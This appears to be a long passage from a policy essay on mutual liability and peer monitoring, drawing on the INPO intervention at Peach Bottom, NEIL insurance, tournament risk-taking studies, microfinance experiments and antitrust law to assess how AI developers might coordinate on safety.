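INPO's hardest-fought case involved a large utility, Philadelphia Electric. The company ran the Peach Bottom and Limerick nuclear stations and owned Peach Bottom jointly with other companies. In January 1988 INPO's president, Zack Pate, sent the utility's board a twelve-page account of what had gone wrong at Peach Bottom. The utility forwarded it to the NRC with a cover letter from a senior executive (Austin 1988).

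INPO had found clear signs of decline in December 1984 and told the company's two top executives. It returned a year later, sooner than normal, and found standards "unacceptably low". It gave the plant a 5, its worst rating, but the managers were defensive. Pate wrote to the chief executive and met him privately, and senior NRC officials also raised concerns with him. In late 1986, after another early evaluation, INPO improved the rating to 4.

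On March 31, 1987, the NRC ordered Peach Bottom to shut down after reports that operators were sleeping on shift. INPO had warned about poor supervision, but it was six General Electric engineers, hired by the utility to make its operators more professional, who exposed the sleeping. They told managers first, without success, and then went to the NRC.

The company asked INPO to form a five-person industry panel to advise on its recovery, but kept blaming the plant rather than head office. In August 1987 a committee of its board asked Pate for a briefing. He warned that the recovery plan might satisfy the NRC but that its improvements were unlikely to last. INPO evaluated the plant the next month and put it back in its lowest category. At a meeting in October, the chief executive asked why INPO was telling him about all these problems when the company had just reorganized.

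By December INPO wanted to see the company's own investigation. Executives refused at first, but agreed after Pate insisted that a safety organization had a right to the facts. Employees had described licensed operators playing video games and having paper-ball fights, and one occasion when everyone in the control room was asleep.

In his letter, Pate called the operators' behavior "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation". He blamed senior management, and complained that people at the plant had lost their jobs while nobody at head office seemed to have been held responsible. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, cites Rees for the claim that INPO got a utility's chief executive and chief operating officer fired by sharing ignored warnings with the utility's board and the NRC. Trout's later article calls this a leak. At Peach Bottom, at least, INPO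 was more open, because Pate asked the company itself to send copies of his letter to its co-owners, the industry's mutual insurer and the heads of the NRC.

The case is evidence that peers can discipline a large member, but not that they can do it alone. INPO identified the problem more than two years before the shutdown. In that time it persuaded the company to adopt improvement programs, but Austin admitted that these had not corrected the root causes. The NRC's order made delay expensive and gave the board a reason to listen. INPO then pressed for changes at head office that the NRC might not have required.

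No dominant company led or paid for this effort. Two of Peach Bottom's co-owners, Atlantic City Electric and Delmarva Power & Light, sued Philadelphia Electric in a dispute that Judge Gerry traced to the NRC's shutdown of the plant. Their large private stake evidently did not give them enough control to prevent the problem.

### The insurer behind INPO

INPO's threats carry more weight because of Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual insurer that covers damage to its members' own plants. Operators formed a forerunner, Nuclear Mutual Limited, in 1973 and NEIL itself in 1980, after Three Mile Island. The two merged in 1997 under NEIL's name, and people who date NEIL to 1973 are counting from the older company. The World Nuclear Association's *Liability for Nuclear Damage* traces mutual nuclear insurance to the 1973 forerunner, while Wikipedia's *Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited*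 dates NEIL to 1980.

This matters for Trout's argument because it means a mutual existed for six years before Three Mile Island without producing anything like INPO, so common ownership was not enough. The later system added a close connection between insurance and inspection.

Companies that buy NEIL's insurance must belong to INPO, and they authorize INPO to show NEIL its evaluation reports. Philadelphia Electric gave this permission in November 1984, just before the first bad evaluation that Pate describes. According to Trout, INPO's findings now affect NEIL's premiums. A poorly run plant can therefore cost its owner money before anything goes wrong, whereas the retrospective layer charges owners only after an accident.

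After Three Mile Island, the NRC began requiring owners to insure each site for the cost of stabilizing and cleaning up a damaged reactor. The minimum is now $1.06 billion, and the NRC reports that only NEIL currently provides this cover to plant owners. An operator is legally free to leave INPO, but it could then lose the insurance that federal rules require.

NEIL is also a mutual liability group, since members share the cost of damage to one another's plants. They pay premiums in advance, and NEIL can demand more if claims are unusually high, although it has never done so. Constellation could owe up to about $297 million in a year. When claims are low, NEIL can return money to its members, and Constellation expected about $114 million for 2025. Members benefit from a safe year much sooner than they would under a scheme that charges them only after disasters.

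NEIL also protects its stronger members from having to cover weaker members' unpaid shares. Every member, large or small, must have an investment-grade credit rating or provide some other assurance that it can pay, such as a deposit, a financial guarantee or a letter of credit. The retrospective layer reduces the risk of unpaid shares by limiting what owners must pay in any one year. Constellation would need almost seven years to pay its full $3.5 billion at the maximum annual rate.

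### Who carried whom?

Large operators do not seem to have carried small ones. They pay INPO more in total, but they also have more reactors, and the formula probably charges small owners a little more per reactor. If large companies lend more than their share of experts, they may contribute somewhat more than their dues suggest. Even so, the arrangement is far from Olson's simple case, in which the largest member pays for everything.

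Olson could still be right, because he expected the largest member to carry the others when members decide separately how much to contribute. Nuclear operators instead agreed on a joint budget and a contribution formula, and made it difficult to leave. The largest operator has only 22 percent of the shared liability, so it had good reason to want such an agreement. A group whose largest member owed 60 percent might not have needed one.

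The NRC did much to make this work, though it did not create INPO. Its insurance requirement makes membership in INPO, a voluntary body, close to a condition of running a reactor. Its power to close a plant also gives executives a reason to heed private criticism before it becomes public. Trout adds that the continuing threat of stricter regulation may be essential to sustaining self-regulation. Judging by Peach Bottom, INPO could still have inspected plants and spread good practice without the NRC's power to close them, but it would have struggled against a company determined to ignore it.

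The relationship can also make the regulator less active. POGO quotes an NRC official who complained in 1987 that the agency had essentially left the industry to regulate itself. In 2026 the NRC planned to inspect plants less often, and its chair, Ho Nieh, justified the change partly by the strength of the industry's own safety culture. Nieh told Camacho that INPO's process was far more intrusive than anything the NRC does. The American Nuclear Society's *TerraPower becomes first advanced reactor company to join INPO* reports that Nieh worked at INPO on loan from a utility before joining the commission, so he knows the organization well but is not a detached judge of it.

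It is unclear whether new companies with less at stake will take part in the arrangement. Camacho found that only one of the nine companies in a federal pilot program for advanced reactors had joined INPO's program for suppliers. Aalo Atomics, one of the other eight, wanted to know how the NRC would oversee small commercial reactors before committing. Companies don't have to join the retrospective layer for reactors below 100 megawatts, so a company that owns only such reactors would owe nothing for an accident at a large plant. But an accident at one of its reactors could still damage the whole industry's reputation, so established operators would have a strong reason to monitor the company even if it had little reason to monitor them.

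## Do firms that are behind take larger risks, and can careful members restrain them?

A small new company may need watching because it has little money at stake. In a technological race, a firm that is behind may also need watching, because it has two possible reasons to take larger risks.

One reason a firm that is behind may take larger risks is that playing safe would keep it behind. Suppose two firms compete for a market that only one can win, and the leader is 10 points ahead with one round to go. Each firm can gain 10 points by working carefully, but if both do so, the laggard loses. The laggard could instead take a gamble with a 30 percent chance of gaining 25 points and a 70 percent chance of losing 5. The gamble gains only 4 points on average, compared with 10 from careful work, but it gives the laggard a 30 percent chance of beating a careful leader.

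The second reason a firm that is behind might take larger risks is that it may have less to lose. A disaster costs a firm its future profits as well as its present assets, and a firm that expects to lose the race doesn't expect much profit. This resembles Shavell's judgment-proof problem. But a very rich company that is behind may still have a lot to lose, in which case only the first reason applies.

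### When do leaders gamble too?

Cabral (2003) models the first reason in *R&D Competition when Firms Choose Variance*. In each period of an endless race, every player chooses between a technology with steady results and one whose results vary widely. Cabral gives conditions under which the leader chooses the steady technology and the laggard chooses the variable one.

Leaders do not always play safe, though. *Go for broke or play it safe?* (Anderson and Cabral, 2007) models two players who can change how much the gap between them varies but not its average movement. A player's earnings rise with its lead, up to a ceiling, and fall as it drops behind, down to a floor. Near the ceiling, a bigger lead adds almost nothing, while a setback could lower earnings a lot. Near the floor, falling further behind takes away almost nothing, while catching up could raise earnings a lot. Patient players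 therefore play safe when far enough ahead and gamble when far enough behind. Under a further condition, both gamble when neither is far ahead, and one of them soon becomes dominant.

A leader also has more reason to gamble when it faces several rivals, according to *Strategic Mutual Fund Tournaments* (Chen, Hughson and Stoughton, 2024). It has to beat the luckiest of them, and the best result among the rivals is likely to be higher when there are more of them. The table illustrates this with invented figures and assumes that all the rivals are equally far behind and all gamble. The lead is in standard deviations (a measure of spread) of a rival's result.

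| Situation | Leader's chance of winning if it plays safe | If it gambles |
|---|---|---|
| One rival, almost no lead | 50% | 50% |
| One rival, lead of 1 | 84% | 76% |
| Two rivals, almost no lead | 25% | 33% |
| Two rivals, lead of 1 | 71% | 63% |

A leader with one rival does better to play safe, however small its lead. If it has two rivals, it does better to gamble until it is about half a standard deviation ahead, and with more rivals it needs a larger lead before it should play safe.

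In these models, the laggard stays in the race whatever happens, but *Hail Mary Pass* (Liu, 2023) lets it quit. Each of two contestants pays a running cost to compete, and at any moment the one in front may win the prize. Careful work produces steady progress, while a risky approach makes progress fluctuate and may be faster or slower on average. The laggard always takes the risky approach, however poor the odds, until it falls too far behind and gives up.

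What the leader does depends on how good the risky approach is:

- If it is no faster on average than careful work, the leader never uses it.
- If it is somewhat faster, the leader uses it only with a large lead, when one more advance could make the laggard quit.
- If it is much faster, both contestants always use it.

Liu also finds that a larger prize, relative to the cost of competing, keeps a laggard in the race when it is further behind, so firms in a very valuable market should keep competing from more desperate positions. Another of Liu's results is that when the risky approach is slower on average, a laggard continues only because it might get lucky, and would quit as soon as it fell behind if it couldn't take that risk. A liability group that banned such gambles would in effect force the laggard out of the race, so the laggard would probably resist the ban.

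Cutting safety usually brings a sure gain in speed and a small chance of a large loss, which makes it somewhat different from choosing a variable technology. *Competition and Risk-Taking* (Gürtler, Struth and Thon, 2022) comes closer to this with a model in which contestants choose how fast to work, and faster work leads to more mistakes. Those who trail always work faster than they would if there were no prize. Leaders may also work faster, or they may slow down because they have a good chance of winning if they avoid mistakes. Trailing contestants slow down as the gap widens, because extra speed is less likely to be enough, and speed up when more rivals trail alongside them. If the gap is small, adding rivals makes everyone work faster.

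### Fund managers, weightlifters and biathletes

Investors tend to put new money into mutual funds that finish the year near the top of their category, and managers earn more when their funds grow. A manager who trails in June therefore has a reason to take larger risks in the second half of the year. Brown, Harlow and Starks (1996), in *Of Tournaments and Temptations*, examined 334 growth-oriented funds between 1976 and 1991. Funds that were losing at mid-year increased how much their returns fluctuated by more than funds that were winning. The difference grew as the industry expanded and investors paid more attention to performance.

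Later work weakened this finding. When Busse (2001), in *Another Look at Mutual Fund Tournaments*, measured volatility from daily instead of monthly returns, the difference disappeared. Busse traced the earlier result to a bias in the monthly estimates, which arises because a fund's returns on consecutive days are related.

Chen and colleagues also used daily returns, with 58,419 annual records from 1999 to 2022. Compared with funds in the middle, those leading at the end of June reduced their annual volatility by 0.421 percentage points, and the funds with the largest leads reduced it most. But trailing funds also reduced theirs, by 0.337 points. They took slightly more risk than leaders, by less than a tenth of a percentage point, only because leaders had reduced their risk more.

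The model doesn't explain why trailing managers became more careful. Chen and colleagues suggest that the managers feared losing their jobs. If so, one of the two reasons for gambling can be present without the other. These managers were behind, which gave them a reason to take chances, but they still had jobs to lose.

Weightlifting allows a more direct measurement, because athletes must announce how much they will try to lift. They get six attempts, and a heavier weight improves their score if they succeed but makes failure more likely. Genakos and Pagliero (2012), in *Interim Rank, Risk Taking, and Performance in Dynamic Tournaments*, followed 3,763 athletes at Olympic Games and at world and European championships from 1990 to 2006. They compared each athlete's choices at different ranks within one competition, so differences in ability between athletes don't distort the result.

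An athlete announced about 1.8 kilograms more when in sixth place than when in first, or half the average increase from one attempt to the next. The difference was about 0.9 kilograms in simpler estimates. Risk-taking declined below sixth place, and below seventeenth it was no different from first. The largest differences between neighboring ranks were between first and second and between third and fourth. The gap between third and fourth makes sense because only the top three win medals, so an athlete in fourth has much more to gain from moving up one place than an athlete in third.

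Biathletes ski between rounds of shooting, and skiing hard makes it difficult to shoot straight. Gürtler and colleagues studied 130 World Cup races and found that athletes skied faster before the last round when rivals were close. Those who skied one standard deviation faster missed about 6 percent more targets.

Not every study finds that competitors that are behind take larger risks. *Leading-effect, risk-taking and sabotage in two-stage tournaments* tested this prediction among professional teams, some of which began with an advantage, and found no support for it.

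The evidence from weightlifters and biathletes suggests that competitors close enough to catch up are the most tempted to take risks, and Liu's laggard also quits when the gap becomes too wide. The most reckless competitor is therefore probably not the one in last place. A liability group would need to watch the firms just behind the leader at least as closely as those far behind.

It is uncertain how far any of this applies to companies. Athletes and fund managers can see their rank, know when the contest ends, and soon get another chance. Firms in a technological race may disagree about who is ahead, and some may have only one chance. A weightlifter who fails also spoils only his own result, whereas a firm in a liability group can pass most of the cost of a disaster to others, so it may be more tempted to gamble than the sports evidence suggests. But many gambles by a firm that is behind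 would harm no one else. A firm that bets everything on an unusual design, for example, may go bankrupt without hurting the public. Other members have reason to stop only the gambles that make a disaster more likely.

### How much detection and punishment does it take?

A firm that cares only about its expected gains and losses will refrain from cutting safety if

Δp × K + q × S ≥ G.

G is the firm's gain from cutting safety, Δp is the added chance of a disaster, and K is what the firm has at stake, including the value of its future business. The first term is therefore the firm's own expected loss. The second is the expected punishment, where q is the chance that other members detect the cut and S is the sanction they can impose.

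Suppose that skipping some tests would be worth $2 billion to a firm but add 1 percentage point to the chance of a disaster that would take everything it has. A firm with $500 billion at stake would lose $5 billion on average by skipping the tests, so it would choose to run them. A firm with $5 billion at stake would lose only $50 million on average, so deterring it would require an expected penalty of at least $1.95 billion. Since no sanction can take more than the firm's $5 billion, the firm would have to face at least a 39 percent chance of losing everything as punishment for skipping the tests.

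| At stake | Firm's own expected loss | Lowest chance of losing everything that deters it |
|---|---|---|
| $500bn | $5bn | None needed |
| $200bn | $2bn | None needed |
| $50bn | $500m | 3% |
| $20bn | $200m | 9% |
| $5bn | $50m | 39% |
| $2bn | $20m | 99% |

Below about $1.98 billion, even certain detection would not be enough. The judgment-proof problem applies to the group's punishments as well as to court-awarded damages, because a firm that can't pay for a disaster can't pay a large fine either.

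Inspectors can deter the firm more easily if they catch it early enough to deprive it of the gain. If detection both cancels the $2 billion gain and costs the firm everything, a 28 percent chance of detection is enough to deter the firm with $5 billion. But if detection only cancels the gain, as when members can only tell a firm to resume its tests, the chance has to be about 97.5 percent.

Other members have good reason to try to restrain the small firm. If the disaster would cause $500 billion of harm, the small firm could pay $5 billion and the group would owe the remaining $495 billion. The skipped tests would cost the others $4.95 billion on average, assuming they could pay, and a dominant member with half the liability would bear about $2.5 billion of that. That member would gain from an inspection program that cost several hundred million dollars, if it worked. It would even gain by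 paying the small firm $1.95 billion to keep testing, though this would encourage every other small firm to threaten to be careless.

However, limited inspection may achieve very little. A 30 percent chance of losing everything would not deter the firm with $5 billion, and raising the chance above 39 percent would add no further deterrence. In the earlier example of firms A to E, each dollar of monitoring reduced the risk a little. Here, small contributions deter nobody until together they pay for enough inspection to reach the 39 percent threshold, so a member that can pay for the whole program is especially useful. Even a little inspection may help in another way, though, by finding faults that a firm would be glad to fix.

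Detection also fails to restrain a firm that faces no sanction it takes seriously. At both Peach Bottom and Greensill Bank, the industry's own inspectors found serious problems but could not get managers to fix them in time. In the formula, q was fairly high but S was too low. Expelling a weak member is a stronger sanction, but it could cause the failure the group wants to avoid.

A firm's position in the race affects the formula mainly through G. Suppose a firm is worth $20 billion and a 9 percent chance of losing everything is enough to restrain it. If it falls behind and investors cut its value to $5 billion, the chance needed to restrain it rises to 39 percent. If catching up has also become more urgent, so that skipping tests is now worth $3 billion, the chance needed rises to 59 percent. A firm that falls behind can therefore become harder to restrain because it has less to lose in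 a disaster, less for the group to take, and more to gain from skipping tests.

By contrast, a rich laggard with $500 billion at stake restrains itself unless the gain exceeds $5 billion, but the gain could easily be larger. If the winner of the race expects to earn $1 trillion, raising a firm's chance of winning by one percentage point is worth $10 billion. The group could then restrain the firm with a 10 percent chance of a $50 billion fine, which the firm would be able to pay. Wealth doesn't guarantee that a laggard will be careful, but it makes the laggard much easier to deter, unless the company can move the dangerous work to a subsidiary.

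The formula leaves out what firms believe. If managers think that skipping tests adds only 0.1 percentage points to the risk, the company with $500 billion expects to lose $500 million and skips them to gain $2 billion. The threat of losing its own assets can't restrain a firm that doesn't recognize the danger. Inspectors might still help by showing managers evidence of the risk, or by recommending a sanction certain enough to matter whatever managers believe about the risk.

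### What happens when cautious and risk-loving borrowers share liability?

Researchers have studied mixed groups most closely in microfinance, the kind of lending that Stiglitz described. He expected borrowers who choose their partners to sort themselves by risk, and Maitreesh Ghatak developed the argument in 1999. Everyone wants a safe partner, but a safe borrower gains more from having one, because a borrower pays a partner's debt only when their own project succeeds, and safe borrowers' projects succeed more often.

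For example, suppose safe projects succeed 90 percent of the time and risky ones 50 percent, and a successful borrower must pay $100 if their partner fails. Swapping a risky partner for a safe one lowers the chance that the partner fails by 40 percentage points. This saves a safe borrower $36 on average, since they succeed 90 percent of the time, but saves a risky borrower only $20, since they succeed half the time. A risky borrower therefore can't offer a safe one enough to make up for being a worse partner.

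*Microfinance Games* (Giné, Jakiela and colleagues, 2010) tested this with small-business owners and workers at a market in Lima, Peru. Players received loans and chose between a safe project and a risky one that paid more on average. In the joint-liability games, a player whose project succeeded had to repay the loan of a partner whose project failed. When players could choose their partners, the most cautious tended to choose one another.

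When the researchers assigned partners at random, cautious players often became less cautious. A player with a safe project always had money, and so always had to pay when a partner's gamble failed. If each loan is $100, the safe project earns $200, and the partner's risky project fails half the time, the cautious player keeps $100 when the partner succeeds and nothing when the partner fails. Since the safe project no longer guarantees an income, the player may as well choose the risky one, which has a higher average return.

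Joint liability increased risk-taking in these games when players could talk to each other, and made little difference when they could not. It still raised the share of loans that the lender recovered, because partners paid for one another, and the most cautious players bore most of this cost. Barring players who defaulted from borrowing again sharply reduced risk-taking, even without joint liability. In terms of the restraint condition, this rule gave borrowers more to lose.

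Companies would probably sort themselves in the same way, since a careful firm has more reason than a reckless one to avoid a reckless partner. A compulsory group would prevent this sorting, but it would also create mixed partnerships like those that led cautious players in Lima to gamble.

Whether cautious companies would respond in the same way depends on their wealth. The Lima players changed projects because they could lose everything they had earned if a partner failed, which resembles the domino effect Kornhauser and Revesz described among moderately rich firms. A company that could pay its share and remain rich would still have good reason to avoid a disaster of its own.

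Fischer (2010), in *Contract Structure, Risk Sharing, and Investment Choice*, varied what partners could see and what they could forbid. Clients of an Indian microfinance institution played in pairs for up to a week's income. They could choose to give each other money, so a player who won a gamble could compensate the partner who had been exposed to it. Fischer compared several kinds of contract, each with full and with limited information.

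With limited information, players saw only whether their partner had earned enough to repay the loan. Joint liability then led players who were comfortable with risk to take significantly more of it, but they gave their partners no more when a gamble succeeded, so they were free riding on their partners' guarantee. With full information, no increase in risk-taking was apparent. When players needed their partner's approval for a project, they took even less risk than people who invested alone.

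The finding about information seems the most useful for a liability group. Ordinary competitors are closer to Fischer's players with limited information, so shared liability could make the bolder ones more reckless unless somebody pays for inspections. But information alone may not be enough. Fischer's players could also respond to a selfish partner by giving less in later rounds, and the Lima players who talked to each other took more risks.

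The finding about approval also applies to liability groups, but their members would want to forbid some risks that are worth taking. In both experiments, the risky project earned more on average, so a partner who blocked it was often blocking a good investment. Partners did so because they would share any loss but had no right to a share of the profit. Members of a liability group would have the same incentive, and a member that competes with the applicant would have a further reason to refuse.

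Fischer also tried a contract under which partners split all their income equally, as joint owners would. Players took more risk and earned more than under any other contract. They also defaulted least, because they almost always arranged their investments so that even the worst result would repay both loans. Companies could partly copy this by owning shares in one another. A member that would profit from a rival's success would have less reason to veto a sensible risk, but also less reason to compete.

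## Who monitors the largest member, and can it use the group against smaller rivals?

The temptation to block a competitor's good risks is most worrying when the largest firm in the industry does the inspecting, because the other firms may be unable to inspect it in return.

### What the others would spend on watching A

In the example of firms A to E, A did all the monitoring because it owed half of a $100 billion residual loss. If A causes the disaster and leaves $100 billion unpaid, the other four must cover it, and their shares double to 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent. B then owes the most, and under the contribution rule it spends about $139 million a year monitoring A, which cuts the yearly probability of the accident from 2 percent to 0.125 percent. A's monitoring of a smaller firm cut that probability to 0.1 percent, so the group seems almost as safe when A is the firm that might cause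 the accident.

But B may not have $40 billion. If it owns only $10 billion, it can lose no more than that, so it monitors as if its share were 10 percent. It then spends about $69 million, and the probability is 0.5 percent. The table assumes the four firms' assets are proportional to their shares.

| Firm | Share if A fails | Monitoring it would want if it could pay | Assets | Monitoring it would want with those assets |
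|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 40% | $139m | $10bn | $69m |
| C | 30% | $124m | $7.5bn | $55m |
| D | 20% | $104m | $5bn | $35m |
| E | 10% | $69m | $2.5bn | None |

Together these firms could pay only $25 billion, and victims would bear the other $75 billion. B also has no more reason to prevent an unpaid loss of $250 billion than one of $25 billion, because 40 percent of $25 billion already takes everything it has.

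A is probably also harder to monitor, since a large developer runs more projects. If the same reduction in risk took twice as much monitoring, B would still spend about $69 million, but the probability would fall only to 1 percent.

A's own wealth makes up for some of this. If A is worth $500 billion and the others owe nothing until that is gone, a $600 billion disaster would leave $100 billion unpaid. Monitoring by the others therefore matters most if A underestimates the danger or is desperate to win the race.

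### What small members lack besides money

D may not employ anyone who has trained a model comparable to A's, and it can't test models A hasn't released. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) cites reporting that many OpenAI and Anthropic employees believe their companies' most powerful internal models can no longer be safely released. A rival could examine those models only if the developer gave it access.

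Small members would also struggle to punish A. Expelling it would remove the firm that pays half the cost of everyone else's accidents, and B's share of that cost would rise from 20 to 40 percent. If votes were proportional to shares, A could also block the expulsion. At Peach Bottom, the industry's inspectors prevailed over a large utility only with a federal regulator's power behind them.

A startup that rents its computers from A, or hopes that A will buy it, has a reason not to report A's mistakes. Microsoft has invested in OpenAI, Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic, and all three also sell computing power. Investment can also encourage monitoring, because an investor loses money if a developer it partly owns causes a disaster.

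An outside monitor would solve some of these problems. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026) that every frontier developer give a team of outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees. The evaluators would check training processes as well as finished models, and report incidents. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for its competitors, and has since started working with such evaluators.

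The small members would then need neither their own experts nor A's permission for each inspection. But the arrangement depends on who picks the evaluators, because an evaluator that A can choose and dismiss may be no tougher on A than B would be. Amodei named METR, which tests AI models, as an example of an evaluator. David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of science and technology advisers, objected that METR has close ties to Anthropic's investors and staff.

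### How a safety rule can raise rivals' costs

Olson worried about the small exploiting the large, but in a 1983 article, *Raising Rivals' Costs*, the economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman described how the reverse can happen. A firm can profit from a change that raises everybody's costs if its competitors' costs rise sufficiently more than its own. The competitors then charge more or sell less, so the firm can raise its prices or take their customers. Unlike selling below cost to ruin a rival, which loses money at first, this strategy can be profitable immediately and works even if the rival survives.

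Suppose a mutual liability group requires each developer to pay for a $50 million audit every year. The audit costs A 0.25 percent of its $20 billion revenue and E 10 percent of its $500 million revenue. If E closes and A picks up half of E's sales at a 40 percent profit margin, A earns an extra $100 million and is $50 million better off after paying for its own audit.

A can gain even more from a standard based on what it already does, because then only its rivals have to change. The US Supreme Court case *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982) concerned a device that shuts off a boiler when the water runs low. An executive of the dominant manufacturer was vice-chairman of the committee that interpreted the society's boiler safety code. He helped draft a question to the committee, and its answer cast doubt on the safety of a new competitor's device. The manufacturer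 used the answer to discourage customers from buying the competitor's device, and the court held the society liable.

In *Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel pipes for electrical wiring recruited 230 people to attend a fire-safety association's meeting and vote against approving plastic pipes. The proposal lost by 394 votes to 390. Both cases involved real safety codes and organizations that were not set up to harm anyone.

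Monitoring gives A another advantage, because anyone who inspects a developer's safety work may see its training methods, unreleased models and plans. If A supplies most of the inspectors, it learns most of this information. INPO and the German banks have rules against using such knowledge commercially, but an engineer who has seen how a competitor solved a problem can't forget it.

A's motives are especially hard to judge in a liability group because, if E closes, A both gains customers and faces less risk of paying for another firm's accidents. One test is whether a cheaper rule would be just as safe. If a shared laboratory could find the same faults for $5 million per firm, A would have trouble justifying separate audits at $50 million.

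### Why private gains may also help

A might not monitor enough without some private gain. The contribution rule leads it to spend $150 million, while the best total for the group is $184 million. If A also got 50 cents of private benefit from each dollar it spent on monitoring, it would spend exactly $184 million. At 80 cents, it would spend $230 million, and the last $46 million would cost more than the added safety was worth to all five members combined.

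The extra $46 million may still be worth spending if the benefit consists of useful knowledge or a better reputation, but if it comes from rivals' losses, the group is paying for inspections that mostly move money to A.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes a harmless private gain in recruitment. Many people joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and Amodei asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. Those companies, he writes, almost always become more interested in the practice. He calls this a "Race to the Top" and says it works best for the leading company, although being ahead also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic's example draws others into racing toward superintelligence as well as toward better safety, and considers Anthropic's own standards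 far too low.

Another reply is that small firms should sometimes bear a heavier burden relative to their size, because firms with little to lose are the hardest to deter.

The group also gives A a reason to keep its competitors in business, because they share its liability. If B closed, A's share of a smaller firm's disaster would rise from 50 to 62.5 percent. But if such a disaster has a 0.1 percent chance of happening each year, the increase would cost A only $12.5 million a year on average, and the profit from taking over B's customers could easily be larger.

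### What American law lets competitors agree on

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn a few kinds almost automatically, such as agreements to fix prices or divide up customers. They judge most others under the rule of reason, weighing an agreement's harm to competition against its benefits. Friedman thinks genuine safety agreements would plausibly pass this test.

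That seems right for shared tests and research, but an agreement to slow down is legally riskier. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended their ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe work. The Supreme Court rejected the defense because defendants can't argue under the rule of reason that competition itself is harmful. AI developers who agreed to delay their models because racing is dangerous would be making a similar argument.

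Companies have had less official guidance on collaborating with competitors since December 2024, when the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department withdrew their 2000 guidelines on the subject. According to American Action Forum's *AI, Algorithmic Pricing, and Information Exchanges*, the agencies said the guidelines relied on outdated methods and did not address technologies such as AI. In February 2026, the agencies opened an inquiry into replacing the guidelines. Arnold & Porter's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026) lists information sharing among the inquiry's topics. The public had until May 21 to respond, according to the Justice Department's *DOJ and FTC Extend Deadline for Public Comment* (2026).

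Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026) reports that Omeed Assefi, acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, wanted a strong AI industry but also to prevent unlawful collaboration and information sharing. Sharing information through an intermediary can still create antitrust risk. The Justice Department accused Agri Stats, which collects data from meat processors, of distributing sensitive information that helped them raise prices and cut output. American Action Forum cites the resulting settlement as a reason for clearer rules.

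Developers can ask the agencies about a plan in advance, but an answer often takes months, according to Just Security. If the members of a joint venture notify the government about it, the National Cooperative Research and Production Act reduces the damages the venture might have to pay. The Act helps little with urgent safety work, which often has no formal contract to report.

Some cooperation happens anyway. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry nonprofit. The International Center for Law & Economics cites a report from April 2026 that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had begun using the forum to share information about "adversarial distillation", or copying a model by training another on its outputs. The three companies were still unsure how much they could lawfully share. All three had a commercial interest in solving that problem,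 whereas it is harder for a company to tell competitors about its own safety failures.

Lawfare suggests a legal safe harbor for safety collaboration, perhaps modeled on the existing antitrust exemption for sharing information about cyberattacks. CEI, a free-market advocacy group, asked the agencies for guidance specifically on AI safety and security.

a16z's *Response to the FTC and the DOJ's Request for Comment* (2026) makes the case for small firms. The venture capital company, which invests in startups, argues that legal uncertainty hurts them most because they can't afford to have lawyers examine every collaboration. It wants safe harbors to depend partly on market power and industry concentration. This would make it harder for A to use safety agreements against its rivals, but a liability pool that included A would also find it harder to qualify.

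Under a doctrine that American courts developed in the 1960s, competitors may jointly ask Congress for a law even if they want it to harm their rivals. Anthropic and OpenAI can therefore campaign for compulsory limits that they might not be allowed to agree on privately.

### What European law allows

Article 101 of the EU treaty forbids agreements that restrict competition, specifically including those that limit technical development. An agreement to slow AI progress would fit that description closely. It could still be lawful if it produced real benefits, gave consumers a fair share of them, imposed only necessary restrictions, and didn't eliminate competition.

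Common standards are easier to defend. Under the European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors, a standard is normally acceptable if anyone may help write it, the process is transparent, compliance is voluntary, and everyone can use the standard on fair terms. A liability group could meet most of these conditions, but it would probably want compulsory standards, which would need a more detailed justification.

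Cooperation on safety or cleanliness can turn into collusion. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for colluding with Daimler on technology that cleans diesel exhaust. The companies had met the legal minimum but had agreed not to compete by doing better. An AI safety agreement should therefore set a minimum that any member may exceed.

| Agreement between AI developers | Probable legal risk |
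|---|---|
| Warn one another about a dangerous fault | Low, if they leave out prices and launch plans |
| Adopt a minimum test that any firm may exceed | Fairly low, if small firms can help write it and afford to pass it |
| Refuse to deal with a firm that fails the test | Higher, because it resembles a boycott |
| Delay training or releases together | Highest, without a law that permits it |

Peer monitoring needs more than the top two rows, because a group can do little to restrain a reckless member if it can't act against a firm that fails its tests. The explicit antitrust exemption Friedman suggests therefore seems close to essential.

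### Amodei's plan and the charge of capture

In September 2026, Amodei called for developers in democratic countries to coordinate on safety standards and the pace of progress, acknowledging that some of this would be "legally challenging" without government support. Sacks told Anthropic and OpenAI to go ahead and slow down, but not to ask for an antitrust waiver "so you can form a cartel". *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sacks wanted product liability to discipline the companies instead of an approval process. Sacks also suggested that the leading companies agree not to build superintelligence. Each company may lawfully decide this alone, but agreeing on it would be their riskiest option under the antitrust law that Sacks wanted to leave unchanged.

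At the end of that month, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary safety accord at the White House, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #83*. A president's support doesn't by itself exempt an agreement from the Sherman Act.

On November 30 Amodei published an outline for federal legislation with five parts:

- Developers would have to assess the risks of their models.
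- Outsiders would test the models and audit the companies.
- Evaluators would work inside the companies.
- A speed limit would prevent AI from improving itself without restraint. Developers might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build the next one.
- The government would help pace the frontier, with the power to block training or releases.

Amodei opposes a general pause and argues that only a law can make every company comply. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes an unenthusiastic reception outside Anthropic, though OpenAI's leaders called for shared limits of their own on the same day.

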